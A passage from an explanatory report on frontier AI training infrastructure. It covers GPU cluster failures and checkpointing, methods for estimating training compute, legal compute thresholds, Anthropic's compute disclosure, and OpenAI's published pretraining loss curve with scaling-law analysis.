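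Two other runs provide a comparison for that rate. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures for OPT-175B, a model Meta trained on A100s, the generation before the H100. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a run on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. The last row of the table assumes eight GPUs per server.

| Run | Interruptions | GPU-hours per interruption | Same rate on 100,000 GPUs |
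|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B, 992 A100s | one every 14 hours | about 14,000 | one every 8 minutes |
| Llama 3, 16,384 H100s | one every 3.1 hours | about 51,000 | one every 30 minutes |
| Later run, about 32,000 GPUs | one every 2.6 hours | about 83,000 | one every 50 minutes |

The rate per GPU fell about sixfold from the first run to the last. The first row counts restarts, which differ slightly from unexpected interruptions, but that is very unlikely to explain the whole drop. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in the 32,000-GPU run. Faults in the GPUs' main memory alone accounted for 23%.

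Comparable figures for large Blackwell runs are not public, and the failure rate could be higher than in the latest run. A Blackwell GPU has two dies and more memory than an H100, so more can go wrong in each one. Newer chips are not always more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* cites a finding that H100s had memory errors 3.2 times as often as A100s. New installations also tend to have more faults. *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions when training on accelerators early in their life, and some of the buildings in Abilene had probably been open for only weeks when OpenAI needed them for Astra.

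Estimates for network failures differ even more. *MCCL* (2026) assumes that each link lasts five years on average, and calculates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would then have its first failure within half an hour. Alibaba found that 0.057% of such links failed per month, a figure *The Ghost in the Datacenter* also cites. At that rate, 100,000 links would have one failure about every 13 hours. In OpenAI's network, a GPU that loses one of its eight links still has seven-eighths of its bandwidth.

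### Checkpoints and recovery

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters and the optimiser's data. After a failure, the software removes the faulty machine, loads the last checkpoint on the remaining or spare hardware and repeats the training steps completed since it was saved. Saving more often reduces the work that must be repeated but takes more time away from training.

Let *C* be the pause for each checkpoint, *T* the time between checkpoints, *M* the average time between failures and *R* the time to restart. The share of time lost is roughly

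*C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*) + *R*/*M*.

The middle term is included because a failure happens, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. The best interval between checkpoints is √(2*CM*). Suppose a checkpoint takes 10 seconds, a restart takes 5 minutes and the job fails every 30 minutes. The best interval is then about 190 seconds, and the job would lose about 27% of its running time. With the same checkpoint and restart times but a failure every 3.1 hours, as in the Llama 3 run, the loss would be about 7%.

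In the 30-minute case, restarts alone take up 17% of the time, so faster recovery helps more than faster checkpoints. One way to recover faster is to let the other copies of the model continue while the software repairs the one that failed. With 390 copies of 256 GPUs each, the cluster would lose about 0.3% of its speed while one copy was missing. This requires software that can update the model without every copy.

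Smaller clusters can lose little training time when they are operated well. The 32,000-GPU run had 95–97% effective training time, and *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) gives 99% for a cluster of thousands of GPUs. The operators of that cluster excluded from large jobs any machine that had already failed, because it was more likely to fail again even after repair. By contrast, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an estimate that Meta spent 56% of the OPT-175B training time dealing with failures. No developer has published the corresponding share for a run on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs.

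### Stragglers and silent errors

A straggler, which is a GPU or link that works more slowly than the rest, can hold up a run without failing. It may be too hot, or a network card may have the wrong settings. If one GPU in a 100,000-GPU job is 10% slower and the others have to wait for it, the job can lose nearly as much speed as if it had lost 10,000 GPUs.

Rare delays become common at this scale. If each GPU has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a delay in any step, about 1% of steps are delayed in a job on 1,000 GPUs, and 63% in a job on 100,000. *MCCL* cites an average duration of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion. CoreWeave therefore checks clock speeds, temperatures, power limits and network links before it starts a large job, and looks for slow GPUs while the job runs.

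Silent errors are harder to find because a faulty chip returns a wrong number without warning. The error can enter the gradients and, from there, every copy of the model. Sometimes the loss jumps or the calculation breaks down, but a small error may go unnoticed. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* describes a test that repeats the same training steps on a single server, using the same data and deterministic software. Healthy hardware produces identical checkpoints, so a difference points to a faulty machine.

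### Power swings

Synchronised training also makes a cluster's power use rise and fall abruptly. The GPUs draw the most power during large matrix multiplications and much less while they wait for data. In a cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs with a combined limit of 120 megawatts, a drop from that limit to a third of it would cut the load by 80 megawatts almost at once. A failure or a pause for a checkpoint can also cause a sudden drop. Meta's Llama 3 report had already described swings of tens of megawatts that strained the power grid.

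Operators can limit how quickly GPUs raise their power use, and the GB300 rack's power supplies store energy to absorb short swings in power use. Operators can also keep the load steady by running meaningless arithmetic on waiting GPUs. This arithmetic uses electricity but doesn't train the model, so a cluster's power use can stay high while its utilisation is low.

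## From the number of GPUs to total training compute

Training compute is the total number of FLOP a developer uses to train a model. Few developers publish it, but outsiders can calculate it from how many GPUs ran, how fast they ran and for how long. They can also use the model's active parameter count and the amount of text it processed. OpenAI has disclosed only the approximate number of GPUs for Astra, so any total for that run rests mostly on assumptions.

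### The hardware formula

The hardware formula multiplies four numbers:

training compute = GPUs × peak FLOP/s per GPU × utilisation × seconds

Multiplying the number of GPUs by the peak speed of each gives the cluster's peak speed. Multiplying that by utilisation gives the speed the run achieves, and multiplying again by the run's duration gives total training compute. A thousand GB200 GPUs have a dense BF16 peak of 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation they deliver 10^18 FLOP/s, or 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a day.

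Each input has to describe the actual run. The GPU count should be the average over the run, and the peak throughput per GPU should be the dense figure for the number format used in the utilisation figure. If the duration includes time lost to breakdowns, the calculation has to subtract it. With 90% effective training time, 90 calendar days contain 81 days of training.

Epoch AI used similar inputs to estimate the cost of training 45 frontier models. It took the type and number of chips and the length of each run from developers' disclosures or press reports it considered credible. Developers disclose utilisation even less often than GPU counts, so outsiders usually have to assume a value.

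### The model formula

The other method needs no information about the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter per token for a forward and backward pass combined. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 55 billion active parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, which gives 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters instead of its active parameters would make the result 18 times too high.

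For closed models, outsiders have to guess the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes scaling laws as a framework for dividing a given amount of compute between a larger model and more data. Estimators often use such laws to assume a ratio *r* of training tokens to active parameters. A model with *N* active parameters then needs *rN* tokens, and its training compute is 6*rN*². Overestimating *N* by a factor of two therefore overestimates compute by a factor of four.

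### When the formulas disagree

With the right inputs, the two formulas give the same total, because utilisation (MFU) is defined as the arithmetic in the model formula divided by the hardware's peak. If the totals differ, either an input is wrong or the formulas cover different work.

The assumed utilisation can easily be wrong, as DeepSeek-V3 shows. DeepSeek reported 2.79 million GPU-hours, almost all of them for pretraining. Dividing the training compute of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by that time gives 0.33 petaFLOP/s per GPU. The H800 GPUs have the same peak speed as H100s, so utilisation was about 33% of the BF16 peak, or 17% of the peak for FP8, the format DeepSeek used for most of the arithmetic. An outsider who knew the GPU-hours and the format, and assumed 40% utilisation of the FP8 peak, would have calculated 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, 2.4 times the actual figure.

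The two formulas can also count different work. The GPUs may recompute activations or repeat training steps after a failure, and the model formula doesn't include this extra work. Its factor of 6 also leaves out some of the computation in attention.

In a looped model, each token goes through some of the layers more than once, using the same parameters each time. If half the layers ran twice, each token would take about 1.5 times as much arithmetic as the model formula gives. The newsletter Latent Space (2026) called Astra "lightly looped", citing a post on X. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's architecture, so even a leaked parameter count might not be enough to calculate its training compute.

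Reinforcement learning (RL) makes the hardware formula less reliable. Generating an attempt takes only forward passes, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Generation tends to run at much lower utilisation than pretraining, because the GPU has to read the parameters from memory for each new token. Assuming 40% utilisation for months of RL would usually give far too high a total.

### A worked range for 100,000 GB200 GPUs

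A cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs has a peak throughput of 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s in dense BF16. At 40% utilisation it delivers 10^20 FLOP/s, which over 90 days (7.8 million seconds) comes to 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The table gives totals for different number formats, utilisation rates and durations.

| Format and utilisation | 30 days | 90 days | 120 days | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, 30% | 1.9 × 10^26 | 5.8 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 15 days |
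| BF16, 40% | 2.6 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 12 days |
| FP8, 30% | 3.9 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 8 days |
| FP8, 40% | 5.2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 6 days |

These totals are illustrations, not estimates of Astra's training compute. The same 100,000 GPUs could perform between about 2 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 FLOP under assumptions that all sound reasonable.

The bottom row is the least realistic. It requires 2 petaFLOP/s per GPU, more than NVIDIA's record of 1.65 petaFLOP/s for DeepSeek-V3 on the newer GB300. NVIDIA's measurement of 4,000 tokens per second on GB200s corresponds to 0.89 petaFLOP/s per GPU. At that speed, 100,000 GPUs would do 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, close to the result for BF16 at 40%. A model with more arithmetic per token or one trained largely in NVFP4 might run faster, but a cluster of this size loses more time to failures.

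No outside estimate of Astra's training compute in FLOP appears to be public. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a training duration of 90 to 120 days, without a source. On 100,000 GPUs at 40% of the BF16 peak, that would be 7.8 × 10^26 to 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP. Thompson's *GPT 6* dates pretraining from about January to about July 2026. Six months on the same number of GPUs at the same utilization would be 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, but Abilene probably didn't have that many GPUs free for Astra at the start of the year.

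Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than either of those models. OpenAI's statement that Astra's run was its largest so far fits the forecast but doesn't include a compute figure. Astra's pretraining very probably passed 10^26 FLOP, because OpenAI could have stayed below that only by running the full cluster for less than about two weeks, or at a utilisation well below 30%.

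Even a known compute total would not determine the model's size or the number of tokens it was trained on. At 60 tokens per active parameter, 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP would train a model with 1.5 trillion active parameters on 88 trillion tokens. At DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 400, the same compute would train one with 570 billion active parameters on 228 trillion tokens.

### How long frontier runs last

An analyst who doesn't know how long a run lasted can start from the typical duration. Epoch AI studied 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five with the most training compute at the time. Their training time grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.3 to 1.5. The analysis probably dates from 2025, since its forecast range begins in August of that year.

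Epoch AI also concluded that training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who started later could use better methods and cheaper chips. It estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and that hardware improvements provide 1.35 times as much computation per dollar each year. Together, these estimates imply that a dollar spent on training becomes about 4.05 times as productive for each year the start is delayed.

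If a run must end on a fixed date, a run of *t* years has to start *t* years before then, which lowers its productivity by a factor of 4.05^*t*. Its useful output is then proportional to *t*/4.05^*t*. This is greatest when *t* = 1/ln(4.05), or 0.71 years, which matches Epoch AI's median of 8.6 months. Faster algorithmic progress favors shorter runs, and at sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length is 5.7 months.

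If the past trend continued, frontier training runs would reach the limit of 8.6 months in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The same trend implies a run of about seven months for a model released in September 2026. On 100,000 GB200s at 40% of the BF16 peak, a seven-month run would use 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP. But the construction schedule at Abilene left at most about 140 days for Astra's pretraining at full size, so the average trend is a poor guide to that run.

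Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will need more chips to keep the same growth rate. Epoch AI also thinks developers can add new chips during a run with enough engineering work. That would make the final GPU count even less representative of the average count during the run.

### What counts as training compute

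Even someone with complete records would have to decide which work to include in the total. The narrowest definition covers only the final pretraining run. A wider one covers every stage that changed the finished model, including fine-tuning on example answers and RL.

The difference used to be negligible because, according to Epoch AI, most language models until recently took about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything after it. Since late 2024, developers have expanded RL much faster than pretraining. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, a stage that used 1% as much compute as pretraining would match it in eight months. Epoch AI didn't expect such growth to last much longer than a year. Still, for a model from 2026, a compute figure that doesn't state which stages it covers could easily be off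 by a factor of two.

Neither definition includes failed runs or the experiments developers use to test their methods, which can cost far more than the final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, including final runs. It uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for pretraining GPT-4.5, and says elsewhere that the real figure was probably slightly below $500 million. On either figure, pretraining one of OpenAI's largest models cost no more than a tenth of the 2024 total. The spending estimate depends on press reports and on how OpenAI spreads the cost of its GPUs over several years, but no reasonable adjustment would make the two amounts similar.

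Synthetic data makes it harder to decide which compute counts toward a model's training total. A developer can have a large model write text and then train a smaller model on it. Epoch AI asks whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. The total could also include the compute used to generate the text, which is usually much less than the compute used to train the larger model.

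The table shows how much the choice can matter for a hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters. A larger model, with a trillion active parameters, generates part of the smaller model's training text.

| Work | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 60 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10^25 | 7.2 × 10^25 |
| RL and other post-training | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| Generating 10 trillion tokens with the larger model | 2.0 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
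| Failed runs and experiments | 4.0 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| Training the larger model on 50 trillion tokens | 3.0 × 10^26 | 8.2 × 10^26 |

The widest total is eleven times the narrowest. It can somewhat overstate the compute used for a smaller model, since the larger model may have users of its own and may help train several smaller ones. Adding the larger model's full training compute to each smaller model's total would count the same run several times.

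Continued pretraining causes a similar problem. If a developer trains an existing model on more text and releases it under a new version number, the added training may be only a small part of the model's total training compute. That total is the better measure of how much training produced the model, while the added compute shows how much the upgrade needed.

### Anthropic's disclosure

AI companies rarely give outsiders a chance to check such estimates, but Anthropic did on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for limits on frontier AI, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, adds that these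 include models that advanced the frontier, and that many took far less.

Both Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that outside estimates had typically been too high. McCandlish clarified that the figure includes RL as well as pretraining, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It is unclear whether the figure also includes the compute of larger models that generated training data.

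At 40% of the BF16 peak, a cluster of 100,000 GB200s passes 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days. A 90-day run would total nearly eight times that limit. But Kaplan's statement doesn't include a total for any particular model, and "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the compute of frontier models, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

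Nesov also revised his estimate for the earlier Opus 4 series. The table shows the assumptions he changed and the totals they give in the model formula.

| | Earlier estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Pretraining compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
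| Hardware | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |

At 40% utilisation, the hardware in both columns would need nearly three months. The earlier estimate was therefore consistent with a plausible cluster, run length and model, even though it was about four times the revised one. Agreement between the two formulas is weak evidence when the same person chose the inputs to both.

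The mistake probably began with Nesov's estimate of the model's size, which he based partly on Anthropic's price for Opus. Estimating size from price requires a guess about how efficiently Anthropic serves its users. Nesov had assumed 60–70% utilisation and now considers about 40% more likely. The revised figures are also guesses, and Anthropic has not confirmed them.

An earlier correction was in the same direction. In a note that Willison (2025) quoted, a writer said Anthropic had told him, after he published an article, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The cost supports the claim, because 10^26 FLOP would take H100s about 70 million GPU-hours at 40% of their BF16 peak, or $175 million at $2.50 an hour.

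### Why outside estimates come out too high

Published figures tend to be maxima. Companies announce the capacity of a site or the largest number of GPUs in a run, chipmakers advertise peak speeds, and journalists count the days between the first rumour of a run and the model's release. Multiplying these figures compounds the errors, because most of them are overestimates.

Suppose an outsider assumes 100,000 GPUs, 90 days and 40% of the FP8 peak, which gives 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. If the run averaged 80,000 GPUs for 75 days at 30% of the BF16 peak, the true total was 3.9 × 10^26. The assumed GPU count and duration were each only 20–25% too high, but combined with the overestimated speed, they made the estimate four times the true total.

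Some methods also estimate training compute from a model's capabilities. Epoch AI looked for models likely to have used more than 10^25 FLOP by finding those that scored at least as well on benchmarks as the weakest model known to have passed that level. This can identify candidates as long as capability and compute rise together. If training methods improve, a newer model can match the older one's score with much less compute, and an estimate based on that score will be too high.

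Kaplan attributes the low Claude totals to this kind of progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports his argument that rapid improvements in algorithms have made training compute an insufficient indicator of capability. According to 机器之心, he even thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all require it. A company can therefore need a very large fleet even if its final training runs are fairly small.

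The disclosure also casts doubt on projections based on older estimates. Grok 3, from February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI extrapolated from the trend and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The count may be lower if several of the year's strongest Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP, although other developers could make up the difference.

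However, dividing every estimate by four would be a mistake. McCandlish said that Anthropic doesn't know how much compute other companies use but believes its own training is more efficient than theirs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report. For Astra, OpenAI's GPU count removes one source of error that affected estimates of Claude. The other inputs are still just as uncertain, so a range that covers a factor of ten reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

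### Legal thresholds

Training compute also has legal consequences. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities great enough to pose a systemic risk, though the developer can contest this.

Training compute under these laws includes more than the final pretraining run. California's SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification. The EU law refers to the cumulative computation used for training, and its preamble gives pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The hypothetical model in the table above would fall below California's threshold if only pretraining were counted, but slightly above it if RL were included. It would exceed the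 EU threshold several times over on any definition.

SB 53 counts integer and floating-point operations equally, regardless of precision, so a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one even though a GB200 can do four times as many 4-bit operations per second at peak speed. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs running at 10^20 FLOP/s would pass the EU threshold in 28 hours. Pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP for Nemotron 3 Ultra, so both are below that threshold unless their other training stages used a lot more.

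Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. McCandlish said the company had supported 10^26 in SB 53 only as a starting point, and that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss capable models. According to IT之家, he expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic trains its models efficiently and so more of them fall between the two thresholds. That makes the proposal more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals.

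According to backslashN, the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that would slow AI by monitoring large computing clusters. The arithmetic supports the concern. At 40% of the BF16 peak, 10,000 GB200 GPUs would reach 10^26 FLOP in 116 days. They would fit in 139 racks and draw about 19 megawatts, a small fraction of the power at Abilene, and would be much easier to hide than that site.

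Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that the training methods Anthropic adopted in 2026 are equivalent to about a threefold increase in compute. If its Fable 5 model originally took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer with those methods would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match its successors. A developer without them would need the full 3 × 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.

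## What more training compute does to pretraining loss

More training compute lowers a model's pretraining loss, but each tenfold increase lowers it by less than the one before. The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed from 2023 to 2025, then fell steeply in 2026, the year OpenAI first pretrained a model on more than 100,000 GPUs. The larger number of GPUs explains only part of that fall.

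### What the loss measures

Pretraining loss is a pretrained model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. The error for one token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model gives the next four tokens of a program probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The errors are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 0.83. A few hard tokens can account for most of the loss. In this example, raising the last probability from 0.1 to 0.2 would cut the loss to 0.66.

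Researchers also call this number cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. A loss of 0.83 gives a perplexity of 2.3, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.3 equally likely tokens each time.

Developers measure the loss on text they held out of the training data, so that the model can't have memorised it. Kaplan points out that the loss doesn't depend on RL, because developers measure it before that stage. He calls it an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be.

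### The scaling law

Loss falls so regularly with scale that developers can fit a curve to small models and predict the loss of a much larger one. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no model can get below, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. One shrinks as *N* grows and the other as *D* grows. The published values are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

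Training compute is about 6*ND*, so a developer with ten times the compute can make both the model and the amount of text √10, or 3.16, times larger. The model term then falls by 32% (a factor of 10^0.17) and the text term by 28% (a factor of 10^0.14). Their sum, the reducible loss, falls by about 30%. The table starts from Chinchilla, the main model in the DeepMind paper, and applies the formula to three tenfold increases in compute.

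| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 1.937 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 1.865 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 1.814 |
| 5.9 × 10^26 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.088 | 1.778 |

A cluster of 100,000 GB200 GPUs running at 40% of its BF16 peak would need 68 days for the training run in the last row. That run would use a thousand times Chinchilla's compute to lower the total loss by 8%.

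If a developer splits compute optimally between model size and the amount of training text, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −αβ/(α + β), or about −0.154. Doubling the compute cuts the reducible loss by 10%, and cutting that loss in half takes about 90 times as much compute. The next table applies this to some of the hardware changes discussed earlier, assuming the methods, run length and utilisation stay the same.

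| Change | Compute | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| From 75,000 to 100,000 GPUs | × 1.33 | 4% |
| From H100s to the same number of Blackwell GPUs, in BF16 | × 2.5 | 13% |
| From 100,000 to 400,000 GPUs | × 4 | 19% |
| Ten times the compute | × 10 | 30% |

Later work revised the constants in the law but kept its form. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reconstructed the data from a figure in the DeepMind paper and found that the published constants fit the data poorly. Its new fit has a loss floor of 1.82 and exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37. Under this fit, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%.

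In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The DeepMind paper by Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this, finding that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally.

The law is a limited guide to current models. The DeepMind models were dense and had at most about 16 billion parameters, so the lower rows of the table extrapolate a long way. The constants also depend on the training text, model design and training method, so improving any of these changes the curve.

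### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that developers agree on loss limits and not cross them until they can monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the proposal in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, but consider it worse than other ways to slow development.

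The test set is a fixed, held-out snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Code is more repetitive than ordinary prose, which helps explain why all of OpenAI's losses are far below the DeepMind formula's floor of 1.69. Pachocki chose this measure because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining progress. He adds that code would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on.

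The table combines figures from Pachocki's text with figures 机器之心 read from the curve. The last column gives the model's typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming the loss uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
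| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

The newsletter thezvi notes that pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 trained models other than the unreleased one. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models after the break, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten. Pachocki expects further major capabilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70. At the faster rate, OpenAI's released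 models would reach 0.70 about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra.

GPT-6 Astra is on the steep part of the curve. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model has a loss of 0.819 on the same test, which Microsoft puts in the same range as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's loss is therefore probably between about 0.82 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. It would be at the lower end if GPT-6.2 was further developed from the same pretrained model, which the shared name suggests but doesn't prove.

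### Whether the shape is real

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi, that the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data.

Random error is unlikely to have produced the fall in 2026. If the errors on single tokens had a standard deviation of 2, an average over 100,000 independent tokens would typically be off by about 0.006. Neighbouring tokens in a program are not independent, so the real error would be larger, but probably still well below the drop of 0.14 from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The error could easily be as large as the differences between GPT-4, GPT-4o and o3, so the order of those three models is not reliable.

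A change of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, could distort the flat part of the curve. OpenAI moved to a new tokeniser with GPT-4o, and thezvi raises the concern that the curve may not correct for this. Suppose the old tokeniser splits a piece of code into 30 tokens with an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 27. If the new one splits the same code into 27 longer tokens and the model predicts the code equally well, the total stays at 27 but the loss per token rises to 1.00. GPT-4o could therefore predict text better than its loss per token suggests. This would affect the step from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, but not the steps between later models that use the same tokeniser.

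The age of the test set could also make newer models look better than they are, depending on when OpenAI took the snapshot. A model trained on recent text will have seen newer programming libraries and conventions, so it can predict recent code better. AI models also now write more of companies' code, which may make that code easier for similar models to predict. Neither effect would obviously start in February 2026, so they are more likely to have exaggerated the fall than to have caused it.

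OpenAI also lists limits that would apply even to a perfect measurement. No one needs code predicted for its own sake, and the loss doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining, such as step-by-step reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. The lowest achievable loss is also unknown.

### How much of the fall came from larger clusters

The unknown floor makes it hard to tell how much extra compute the 2026 drop in loss would have required. The table shows how much compute would have to grow, if nothing else changed, to lower the loss from 0.90, about OpenAI's level before 2026, to 0.761. It uses the exponents from the DeepMind paper, which may not hold for code.

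| Assumed floor | Reducible loss before and after | Growth in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 → 0.761 | 3-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.60 → 0.461 | 6-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.40 → 0.261 | 16-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.30 → 0.161 | 58-fold |
| 0.7 | 0.20 → 0.061 | about 2,300-fold |

If the loss floor is low, a somewhat larger and longer run could fully explain the result, but compute alone is not a plausible explanation if the floor is 0.6 or more. A floor of zero would mean that a perfect model could predict every token of the code with certainty, which OpenAI does not expect to be possible.

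OpenAI's network engineers described a pretraining job on 75,000 GPUs in May, which may have been GPT-5.5. GPT-6.2 Astra's run used more than 100,000. A third more GPUs would cut the reducible loss by about 4%. According to thezvi, GPT-5.5 has about the same loss as GPT-4.5, which is 0.876. Astra's total loss is 13% lower than that, and the reducible part fell by an even larger percentage. Achieving this drop through compute alone would take at least 2.5 times as much compute, even if the irreducible loss were zero.

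So the extra GPUs were not enough by themselves. OpenAI could also have trained for longer or used a lower-precision number format, and GPT-6.2 could have had a larger pretraining run than GPT-6, since the Abilene site kept growing. Any of these would raise total compute by more than the extra GPUs alone would.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to "long term research and compute investments" and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Because OpenAI groups research and compute together, its explanation doesn't show how much each contributed. But it does make AI doing its own research unlikely to be the main cause.

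gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, offers a more specific explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and Brockman described GPT-5.5 as two years of research coming to fruition. OpenAI may thus have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research all at once and then made several increases in compute with hardware it already had. The timing fits, since METR's break comes just before GPT-5.5. gw presents this as the explanation that others have to beat, not as established. If it is right, the steep slope is partly a delayed catch-up and may not last.

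### Algorithmic efficiency as a substitute for GPUs

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a method needs to reach a given result. If a new method needs a third of the compute, using it lowers the loss as much as tripling the size of the cluster. Researchers therefore often multiply the physical compute by the gain in efficiency and call the product effective compute.

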